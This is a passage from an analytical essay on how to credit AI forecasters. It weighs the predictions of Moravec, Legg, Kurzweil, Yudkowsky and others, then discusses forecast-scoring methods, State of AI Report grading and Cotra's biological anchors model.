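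In the comments below the essay, Christiano called this reading uncharitable. He traced it to the passage on hardware, which describes a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030. He guessed from the surrounding text that Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience who thinks Yudkowsky misrepresents Moravec, reads the book as predicting human-level AI in 2028. The evidence for that date is a heading on page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years". Kokotajlo looked through the book and concluded that the forty years referred to the computing power of a personal computer. He also found a statement on page 70 that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

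The wording of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) supports 2028 or 2038, depending on the passage. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes its first sentence: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." The publisher's description puts human equivalence in machines "within forty years". Readers who wrote about the book before the dispute also took it to mean one of the later dates. Amol Mali, whose notes from 1995 appear in biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, took it to mean 2038 and added that the world was nowhere close. *MindChildren* took it to mean 2030 and complained in 2003 that hardware had become much faster but software had made no fundamental progress.

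Moravec's recollections are also evidence against treating 2010 as his predicted date for AI. He says that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so when he wrote the book he didn't expect anyone to use the 2010 machine for AI. He explained in his 1998 paper that nobody would devote a $20 million computer to making one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, and that AI would have to wait until the same computing power cost about $1,000.

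Yudkowsky replied to his critics that Moravec may have revised his argument by 1998, with ten more years of hindsight. That is a good reason to be careful about using the 1998 paper to interpret the book, but it doesn't explain the book's own opening sentence.

Yudkowsky might still be right about the forecast's logic: if computing power is what holds AI back, a machine as powerful as the brain should be enough, whatever it costs. Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, noted that such machines had existed for years without producing human-level AI. Moravec's reason for waiting also looks weak now, because AI companies spend far more on computers than he thought anyone would. Gwern replied to Kosoy that Moravec treated cheap computing as a precondition for serious research and never committed to how long that research would take. On this reading, Moravec's prediction did not fail, but it is harder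 to test, because a long delay after the hardware arrives would not count against it.

Moravec should not lose credit over the 2010 date. He has not yet earned any for 2028 or 2038, because neither year has come. Cannell has called him "a true prophet", which gives him credit for a date that could still turn out to be wrong.

### The machines Moravec expected

Moravec foresaw that programs would increasingly learn from examples. He pointed to software for reading printed text. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programmers had to build detectors for parts of letters by hand, but at 100 MIPS they could write programs that learned unusual typefaces from samples. He expected robots to learn from examples too. A manufacturer would process large training sets on a computer perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, then copy the result into every robot it sold. AI companies now do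 much the same with language models, training each model once at great expense and then running many copies of it.

Gwern complains that Moravec downplayed training, and the complaint is correct when applied to Moravec's dates. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a program with human abilities. Training a neural network requires running it a huge number of times, so a computer with only enough power to run such a network would take far too long to train it.

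Moravec was sceptical of neural networks themselves. In *Thinking Nets*, he reviewed a 1994 book whose author thought that neural networks could produce machine intelligence and that expert systems, programs that follow if-then rules taken from human specialists, could not. Moravec thought it "highly improbable" that fully intelligent machines would use either technique alone. In his experience, methods designed for a particular problem often did better. He still held this view in 1998, when he wrote that more specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed "much superior" for robots.

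Some of Moravec's admirers have credited him with predictions he didn't make. Cannell lists AI based on reverse-engineering the brain among the things Moravec and others got right. Moravec did want robots to retrace the evolution of animals, from lizard to mouse to monkey to human. But he used the retina to measure the computing power needed, and he assumed that efficient programs would reproduce what groups of neurons do without simulating the neurons. He also thought the brain was stuck with slow components that robots didn't need to imitate. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a 2019 draft, writes that the success of neural networks has played out much as Moravec and a few others predicted in the 1990s. On neural networks, this gives Moravec credit for an idea he argued against.

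Moravec also expected robots too soon. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. A year earlier, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he had warned that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run. His forecast for 2010 was too bold, but his long-run time scale would prove too timid only if human-level machines came well before 2040.

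Hans Moravec did better at predicting the order in which machines would acquire skills. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI systems won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad while household robots were still clumsy, which fits this picture. But he placed social interaction higher than theorem proving, and language models could hold a conversation years before they could write good proofs.

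### Does compute matter more than new ideas?

In the same peer commentary, the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's belief that hardware determines the pace of AI progress. Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision and speech, which all obviously needed fast computers. Many researchers avoided these fields for that reason and worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would supply that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks could appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

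Moravec illustrated his view with a simple model. A thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and computing power doubles every year. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so they succeed in year 20. If the same money went to ten researchers with much larger computers, the hardware would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because discoveries depend on luck, and more attempts give more chances to get lucky. So even in his own model, compute was not enough. He can't have meant the model as a forecast, since counting from 1998 it would put human-level AI in 2017.

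Chess provides later evidence on this question. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Its developers could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute using modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost using modern hardware. By this measure, hardware contributed far more. But software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old algorithms cannot make good use of a modern computer.

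Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same discussion, argued that forecasts should still put hardware first. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the amount of human research by only a few, and better hardware makes some new algorithms worth developing. This version of Moravec's claim is easier to defend than the version in which ideas hardly matter. New algorithms were needed to make use of the extra compute, but few people would have had a reason to look for them without it.

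### Why neural networks looked unpromising in 2008

Neural networks had disappointed people before. The best-known early ones were Perceptrons. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that two-layer networks had basic limitations, which helped persuade American defence officials to fund reasoning programs instead. Networks came back into fashion in the 1980s and found some practical uses, such as detecting credit card fraud. But around 2008, even the laboratory of Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their most enthusiastic supporters, had achieved little more impressive than winning contests to recognise handwritten digits. Gwern recalls that human-level AI built this way seemed colossally far off.

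Gwern explains this as a trap. When computers are slow and data is scarce, a programmer does best by building human knowledge into the program. A neural network has to learn that knowledge from examples, so it performs worse. Funders see the poor results and spend their money elsewhere. Nobody then trains a large network or finds out that the approach would keep improving with scale after other approaches stopped improving.

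A good demonstration on a supercomputer might have ended the trap years earlier. But researchers did not know the right training techniques, and finding them would have taken many failed experiments on the supercomputer. Gwern thinks earlier inventions would have made little difference for the same reason. The trap ended when computing became cheap enough for researchers to run those experiments on graphics cards made for video games. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained on two such cards, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

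If Gwern is right, the sceptics of 2008 had reasonable doubts. The human brain showed that some network of simple units could be intelligent, but nobody could tell from this whether an artificial one would work in 2015 or 2115. Appeals to future computers sounded like wishful thinking. Gwern asks "what graph should I have believed" and says he can't remember any graph of neural networks' performance from those years that would have helped. Moravec's graph showed the price of computing, and a reader could accept every point on it and still expect another method to outperform neural networks.

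An enthusiast for deep learning in 2008 could have been right by luck. Someone who had good reasons to give it a 30% chance of dominating AI within fifteen years deserves much more credit than someone who gave it 1%. Someone who was simply loyal to neural networks, and would have defended them just as firmly in 1975, deserves less trust the next time than the forecaster with good reasons, even though a score based only on their probabilities would be the same if both had said 30%.

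Gwern does not claim to have foreseen the rise of deep learning. He followed the field after AlexNet and changed his mind gradually, as networks kept improving with size and proved strongest at perception, where earlier AI had been weakest. By 2019, before most of the evidence from large language models, he saw a "nontrivial possibility" that similar methods would scale to human-level abilities.

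### Legg, Kurzweil and Amodei

In a 2023 comment, Gwern wrote that everyone except Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. According to Gwern, Legg predicted in his early writings that deep learning would take off and reach human level in the mid-2020s. About half of Legg's confidence came from the falling price of computing, as Moravec's had. The other half came from neuroscience discoveries in the 2000s, which Legg hoped would show how the brain works, so that DeepMind could combine these insights with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

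The second half of this argument has not held up. Gwern says that DeepMind has forgotten or abandoned most of its neuroscience-inspired research, and that the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is even less brain-inspired than most networks. Legg therefore gets credit for the method and perhaps for the date, but not for his account of how researchers would make the progress he predicted. This matters to anyone who wants his opinion on the next ten years, because he shared the part of his reasoning that worked with many other people.

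Legg is also unusual in having published a probability distribution. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he considered 2025 the most likely year for human-level AI, with a mean of 2028. Human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, but this counts only slightly against his forecast, because he had placed much of his probability on later years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same trend in computing costs. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and expected researchers to learn how to write the software by reverse-engineering the brain. In 2002, he had also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. It is too early to judge his date, but language models became capable without the brain science he was counting on.

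Gwern describes Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a relative latecomer who has published little, but thinks that Amodei's "big blob of compute" idea has aged well. Amodei set out the idea in a 2017 memo, arguing that the amount of compute and data matters far more than clever techniques. His earlier views on what such systems would be like have held up less well. According to Gwern's summary, Amodei thought in 2013 that neural networks would tend not to have goals of their own, or would be easy to confine to answering questions, and could look up facts in databases and manipulate them by transparent logic.

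Another participant objected that language models were mostly used to answer questions. Gwern replied that nothing inside them resembles a database lookup followed by logic. The objection was reasonable in early 2023, but it is weaker now that companies have trained models to carry out tasks on their own. Amodei's case shows that one correct claim may reveal little about whether a person's other claims are correct. He understood what would make the networks better before most people did, but he had misjudged what they would be like.

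### Yudkowsky and Cannell on neural networks

Gwern also defends Yudkowsky's record on neural networks. He says that Yudkowsky never denied they could work, and that Yudkowsky's early writing gave examples of working ones. Yudkowsky's objection was that nobody could see how a network reached its answers, so it would be extremely difficult to make one safe enough to trust with great power. He preferred systems that mathematicians could analyse. Gwern agreed at the time and still does, but he thinks that both of them, along with almost everyone else in their circle, were wrong about the timing.

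A participant in another discussion answered that Yudkowsky had admitted to more than this. In a 2023 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky recalled saying that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI. He added that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected the approach to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. Gwern replied that Yudkowsky had doubted deep learning, which was one of several waves of neural network research, and could still have believed that some network would succeed one day.

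Cannell rejects this defence. He says that people who believed in neural networks had long found the networks' success obvious, and that the hostility to neural networks in Yudkowsky's circle was a strong sign of faulty beliefs. He argues that Yudkowsky's belief that other methods would be safer is no excuse if those methods never had a chance. He also claims that the same mistaken beliefs undermine many of the usual conclusions about AI safety.

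Gwern makes the better case about what Yudkowsky said. Someone can believe that neural networks can work in principle and still doubt that transformers will reach AGI. But Cannell is right that the error was serious, because being wrong about timing matters in a debate about timelines, and a research programme built around safer alternatives needs at least one of them to be feasible in time.

Cannell's further claim about AI safety doesn't follow as easily. Yudkowsky worried that neural networks would be hard to understand, and Gwern quotes Neel Nanda, who studies their inner workings, as saying that the field doesn't know what they do. If networks are opaque, their success makes that worry more pressing. Yudkowsky should lose credit as a forecaster of methods, but rejecting his view of the danger requires a separate argument.

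Cannell also deserves some early credit. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he argued that most of the brain is a general-purpose learning system, similar in principle to deep learning. He says he changed his mind between 2010 and 2014, when he realised that gradient descent, the usual method of training by small changes to the weights, could train large networks without getting stuck in the poor solutions people had feared. The essay is better evidence than his recollection, because he wrote it before large language models existed.

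He also argues that language models resemble people far more than the cold, efficient reasoners Yudkowsky expected. He cites their human-like biases, the similarities between their computations and those of the brain's language areas, and their difficulty with arithmetic and long-term planning. The point about arithmetic is already out of date, given the Olympiad medals. Cannell and Gwern disagree less than they appear to. Engineers may have borrowed little from neuroscience, as Gwern says, and still have produced something that behaves a lot like us because it learned from human writing. Cannell's side correctly predicted the resemblance, but that does not show that anyone needed to reverse-engineer the brain to produce it.

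The table lists each person's claims with the year of the statement, where there is one. A cell is blank if the person's view on that claim is unclear from the texts above.

| Person | Brain-scale computing | Neural networks as the method | Compute over new ideas | Role of brain science | Date of human-level AI | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Supercomputer before 2010, $1,000 computer by 2030 (1988) | Unlikely to suffice alone (1994) | Hardware sets the pace (1998) | A guide to the power needed and the stages to follow (1998) | Common by 2038 (1988); 2040 (1999) | Robots with centrally trained software (1998) |
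| Kurzweil | Extended the cost trend (2005) | | | Would supply the software (2005) | 2029 (2005) | |
| Legg | Extended the cost trend, according to Gwern | Yes, according to Gwern | | Half of his case, according to Gwern | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 (2011) | |
| Cannell | | Yes (2015) | | The brain as a model of general learning (2015) | | |
| Amodei | | | Yes (2017) | | | Easily confined question-answerer (2013), according to Gwern |
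| Gwern | | A real possibility (2019) | Cheap compute had to come first (2019) | | | |
| Yudkowsky | | Doubted that transformers would reach AGI (recalled in 2023) | | | | |

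## When a correct early prediction is weak evidence

A correct prediction is evidence of insight only if people without insight were less likely to make it. Legg's early confidence in neural networks and Moravec's graph of computing costs both look impressive now. How much they should increase our trust in each forecaster depends partly on how many other people were guessing and what else that forecaster got wrong.

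### Remembering only the winners

Suppose that 1,000 people each try to name the five-year period in which human-level AI will arrive, choosing from 20 periods that cover the next century. Twenty of them, or 2%, have real insight and choose correctly half the time. The other 980 pick a period at random. (All these figures are invented.) When human-level AI arrives, about 10 people with insight and 49 guessers will have named the right period, so the probability that a correct forecaster has insight is:

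10 ÷ (10 + 49) ≈ 17%

A correct answer multiplies the odds that a person has insight by ten, because people with insight are ten times as likely to give one. But the odds started at 1 to 49, so most of the people who were right were lucky. A second correct answer on an unrelated question of the same difficulty would raise the probability of insight to about 67%.

This assumes that each person made one prediction. If every guesser had named five different periods over the years, and admirers quoted only the successful one, 245 guessers would seem to have been right, and the probability that a correct prediction reflected insight would drop to about 4%. Checking for this requires collecting everything a forecaster said on the question. For Moravec, that means counting his forecasts from the 1970s as well as the later ones.

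The same problem comes up in the philosophy of science. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, cites Magnus and Callender's point that we can infer little from a theory's success about whether it is true unless we know how often scientists propose true theories.

A bold prediction that comes true can be a sign of bad judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event is likely to rely on intuition and to rave about any new idea. Imagine 100 forecasters, of whom 10 are enthusiasts who expect every new technique to be a breakthrough. The other 90 weigh the evidence, and a third of them foresee any given breakthrough. When a technique does succeed, 10 enthusiasts and 30 careful forecasters will have predicted it, so enthusiasts make up 25% of those who were right but only 10% of the whole group.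 Checking each forecaster's false alarms would show who the enthusiasts are.

Real forecasts show a similar pattern. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell and Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*, and found that the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus had the worst long-term records. A careful forecaster can also reach an unpopular conclusion, so this finding does not discredit everyone who disagreed with the majority about deep learning.

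### Vague claims and easy ones

The philosopher Karl Popper complained that followers of Marx and Freud could explain anything that happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he admired relativity because it made specific predictions that could have failed. A vague prediction is weak evidence even when it comes true, because it would have fitted many other outcomes. If a claim would have fitted 80% of the ways events could have gone, its success favours the forecaster by at most 1.25 to 1 over someone who had no view.

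*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, contains both precise and vague claims. One vague claim was that by late 2025 companies would frequently update their models. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's self-assessment, noted that releases had become more frequent. A reader commented that the scenario had never defined "frequently". The reader had pictured a model that learned from the news every day or week, which had not happened. A prediction can't earn much credit if two people, asked before the outcome is known, disagree about which events would count as a failure.

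Even a precise prediction may be too easy to count as strong evidence. *AI 2027* described companies training models to follow a written specification of good behaviour. Its authors admit that this was already true when they published it and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". A forecaster deserves more credit than other people for such a claim only if they doubted it, and there may have been no doubters. Evaluators can account for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline, such as "nothing will change this year" or "the recent trend will continue".

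People who judge a prediction's difficulty by feel can also underestimate it. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the ten predictions in the State of AI Report's 2025 edition "mostly seem like matters of course". Only two came fully true. One that failed was that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales.

### What a hit rate leaves out

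The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Few commentators on AI check their own forecasts so openly. The authors count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

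Neither percentage measures how good the forecasts were, because the scorecard includes no probabilities. Three forecasters who made the same 69 predictions, 33 of which came true, could have earned very different Brier scores depending on the probabilities they assigned. In this table, a partial hit counts as an event that did not happen, and lower scores are better.

| Probabilities the forecaster might have stated | Average Brier score |
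|---|---|
| 90% for every prediction | 0.43 |
| 48% for every prediction | 0.25 |
| 80% for those that came true, 20% for the rest | 0.04 |

The hit rate also needs a baseline. The authors reject a coin flip as the benchmark because most of their predictions concern unusual events. Someone with no special insight would have had about 14 hits if events of this kind happen 20% of the time, and about 41 if they happen 60% of the time. The authors' 33 hits are an excellent result in the first case and a poor one in the second.

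State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, which gives a verdict and a reason for every past forecast, includes several correct forecasts that only required things to stay as they were. In 2019 the authors predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. They also predicted that Nvidia's challengers would not meaningfully weaken its position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. These may have been sensible forecasts, but we can't tell whether they were better than assuming nothing would change.

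Some of the grades are generous. One prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the day, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (adjustable numbers). The authors recorded a hit for a model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition. Another prediction was that AI agents would surpass human performance in rich game environments. The authors recorded a hit because two research groups had made "progress in this direction". A third hit was for the prediction that a large AI company would acquire or build a chip company. According to a note, the 2024 edition had broadened the wording, although the authors' stated policy is never to edit it. Counting all three as partial hits would lower the strict rate from 48% to 43%.

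The rates for separate topics are even less reliable. The authors score 75% on industry and 38% on investment, counting partial hits as half, and conclude that they are better at predicting what technology companies will do than what dealmakers will do. They may be right, but the investment score comes from only four predictions, and turning one miss into a hit would have raised it to 63%.

### Right for a reason that failed

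A forecaster can predict the right outcome while being wrong about its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples from astronomy. Ptolemy's followers made many successful predictions although they thought the Sun and planets went round the Earth. Adams and Leverrier also relied on false assumptions when they worked out where to look for Neptune. Some philosophers argue that we should trust only the parts of a theory that produced its successes, but others doubt that anyone can identify those parts at the time.

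When judging a new AI forecast, it helps to ask which part of the forecaster's earlier argument led to the correct prediction and whether the new forecast relies on the part that failed. For example, a new forecast from Legg would be more credible if it relied on computing costs than if it relied on neuroscience, the part of his case that failed.

In 2022, the State of AI Report predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as more people became aware of the risks. The report later counted this prediction as correct because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion. But Anthropic also sells AI models, and its investors may have wanted a share of the profits. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that concern about safety was growing as the report expected.

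### Records compiled after the outcome

Anyone who lists past predictions after learning what happened can choose the ones that look best. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists eleven predictions, ten graded as hits and one as partial. The page also states the full record, so it isn't deceptive, but a reader who remembered only the list would think the report's predictions were almost always right.

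A correct early prediction is weaker evidence when someone found it by searching through decades of essays and interviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, if a writer made 100 loose claims about technology, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck, an admirer could cite about ten successes.

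A scorer, ideally someone other than the forecaster, should start from a dated document and grade every claim in it, including those nobody remembers. A dated document also guards against false claims of foresight. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she already had. Most people feel that this is worse than a harmless lie, because she is claiming more support for her theory than it has.

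### Does a theory earn more from what it predicted?

Philosophers disagree about whether that feeling is justified. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) distinguishes accommodation from prediction. A hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. It doesn't matter when the data were discovered. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but his explanation usually counts as a prediction because he seems not to have used the oddity in building his theory.

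In the 1840s, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that prediction seems to matter because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. He thought that if the theory was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data does not make it more credible.

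Patrick Maher's thought experiment is the best argument for giving predictions extra credit. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so this person probably has some reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In that case we trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern.

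Most philosophers now accept some version of a compromise. On this view, prediction has no value of its own but is often a sign of something else that does, such as a reliable method. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify one thing it can show. A model overfits when it matches the accidental quirks of past data as well as the real pattern, which makes its forecasts worse. Someone who predicted the data can't have overfitted them. Hitchcock and Sober use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurate a model will be on new data:

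score = log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data, so a closer fit raises the score. Each extra parameter lowers the score by 1.

The formula helps judge models that people praise for fitting past AI progress. Suppose a researcher fits two curves to measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete. A steady exponential has two adjustable parameters and a log-likelihood of −12.0, while a curve that speeds up over time has three and a log-likelihood of −11.4. (These numbers are also invented.) The accelerating curve fits better but scores slightly worse, at −14.4 against −14.0. The past data barely distinguish the curves, yet they could imply dates for human-level AI many years apart. If the researcher tried a dozen other curves before choosing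 these two, the fit deserves even less weight, because the formula does not account for that freedom.

John Worrall argues that when scientists use data to fix an adjustable number in a theory, the data support the resulting version only if there is separate support for the theory's core. A modeller can use past test scores to estimate how steep a trend has been. But the forecast also depends on the assumption that the trend leads all the way to human-level AI, and the scores give much less support to that.

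Fitting past data still has value. A class's average test score, for example, comes entirely from existing data and is as certain as the scores themselves. Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage, because a scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data that will test it, whereas one who fits a theory to existing data has less to gain. For this reason, he considers the tuning of climate models to past records a legitimate source of support. The argument matters for AI because forecasters often grade their own predictions and have a reason to be lenient. Someone fitting a curve to other people's published measurements does not have that particular reason.

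It can even be unclear which version of a forecast to score. The AI Futures Project found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central *AI 2027* trajectory from its April 2025 model. But the graph it originally published contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. A strict scorer would use 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw the graph. The 1.04 figure still helps show whether the underlying model was sound.

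### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for some two decades. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes how they defended the forecasts that failed. Some said the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen. Others blamed a shock nobody could have foreseen, or said they had made the safer mistake. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

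To test whether the experts learned from their mistakes, Tetlock asked them beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. Under Bayes' rule, these answers determined how much each expert's confidence in their view should change once the outcome was known. Experts who had been right gained roughly as much confidence as they should have, but those who had been wrong lost much less than they should have.

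Any of these defences can be true in a particular case, but people use them unevenly, because forecasters who were right rarely volunteer that they were almost wrong. Partial grades give "almost right" a fixed value. The State of AI Report's 2025 predictions score 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit.

The forecasters attribute many of their misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It had not happened a year later, and they accept the miss, writing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By 2022, though, chips were central to American export controls. "Only the timing was off" is a fair defence if the dispute was over whether governments would ever fight about chips, because some people would have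 said no, but it doesn't answer someone who had agreed about the direction and expected it to take four years.

People debating AI timelines usually disagree only about the date. Most people with long timelines agree that human-level AI will arrive eventually, so its arrival in 2060 would not vindicate someone who had confidently expected it by 2030. Similarly, a sceptic who predicts every year that deep learning is about to stall cannot claim to have been right when progress finally slows, because hardly anyone expects progress to continue at the same rate forever.

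Forecasters who attribute a miss to timing should at least adjust their next forecast for the delay. The AI Futures Project did this by estimating that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65% figure is uncertain. It is an average over categories of prediction, whereas the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to average over categories, even though this made its scenario look worse, because nearly half of the individual predictions were about compute.

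## Credit for a forecasting model: the biological anchors report

A model of AI timelines can be judged in more detail than a single prediction, because its author must write down the assumptions behind the predicted date. The best-known model is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Scott Alexander noted in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in that field, so its view of timelines mattered a great deal.

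Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose many copies would together count as transformative AI. She estimated how much compute the training would take, then projected how much compute developers could buy over time.

### How the report reaches a date

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model needs. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some amount is enough, and looked in biology for quantities, which she called anchors, that might indicate how much. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report lists each anchor's median estimate of the compute needed, in arithmetic operations, and the weight Cotra gave that anchor. The medians are all based on 2020 algorithms.

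| Anchor | Training takes about as much compute as | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if each lesson takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it has the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network needs if each lesson takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
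| Long horizon | A brain-sized network needs if each lesson takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems have used since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight, and they come from a multiplication:

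training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A second of experience is the amount of data a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words for a language model. Cotra based the first factor on the brain's processing power. The number of lessons depends on the network's size, following patterns that researchers had measured in existing networks. The length of a lesson, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a program that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that learns to run a research project. Cotra considered this length the largest uncertainty in the report.

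The lifetime and evolution anchors are simpler. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. For the lifetime anchor, her estimates of the brain's computation gave about 10²⁷ operations. She raised this tenfold and gave it little weight, partly because it implied that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative.

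She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would grow fast until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

For each year, the model adds up the probabilities of all the compute requirements that a developer could meet by then. It gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

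In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason was that AI able to automate most AI research now seemed enough, because it would soon produce everything else. She had also stopped expecting that the first transformative systems must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the shorter training horizons more plausible.

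### Which inputs were right

Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He drew on a 2025 assessment in which John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since 2020 to evaluate a successor model by Tom Davidson.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | Fast until 2025, then doubling every two years | Close |
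| Fall in the price of compute | Halving about every 2.5 years | Close, but her 2020 starting point was wrong by a factor of nearly ten |
| Length of training runs | Left out | One of three factors in the measured growth of compute |
| Progress in algorithms | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| Compute a transformative model needs | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, or more | Unknown |

Cotra found the error in the starting point herself in her 2022 update. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which made her dates two or three years too late.

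Together, the first four rows determine the growth of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander reports that compute for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 (the figures are rounded). He says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year.

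The evidence that Cotra forecast spending and price well mainly covers the years up to 2025, for which she expected unusually fast growth. For later years she assumed combined growth of only about 2.4 times a year (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for price and 1.3 for algorithms), and there is little evidence yet to test those assumptions.

The last row matters most to the dispute about the report, and nobody can fill it in until a transformative model exists. Alexander writes that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it feels like it still has to go. Because that is an impression rather than a measurement, the biological anchors themselves have earned neither credit nor blame so far.

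### Why the algorithmic estimate was too low

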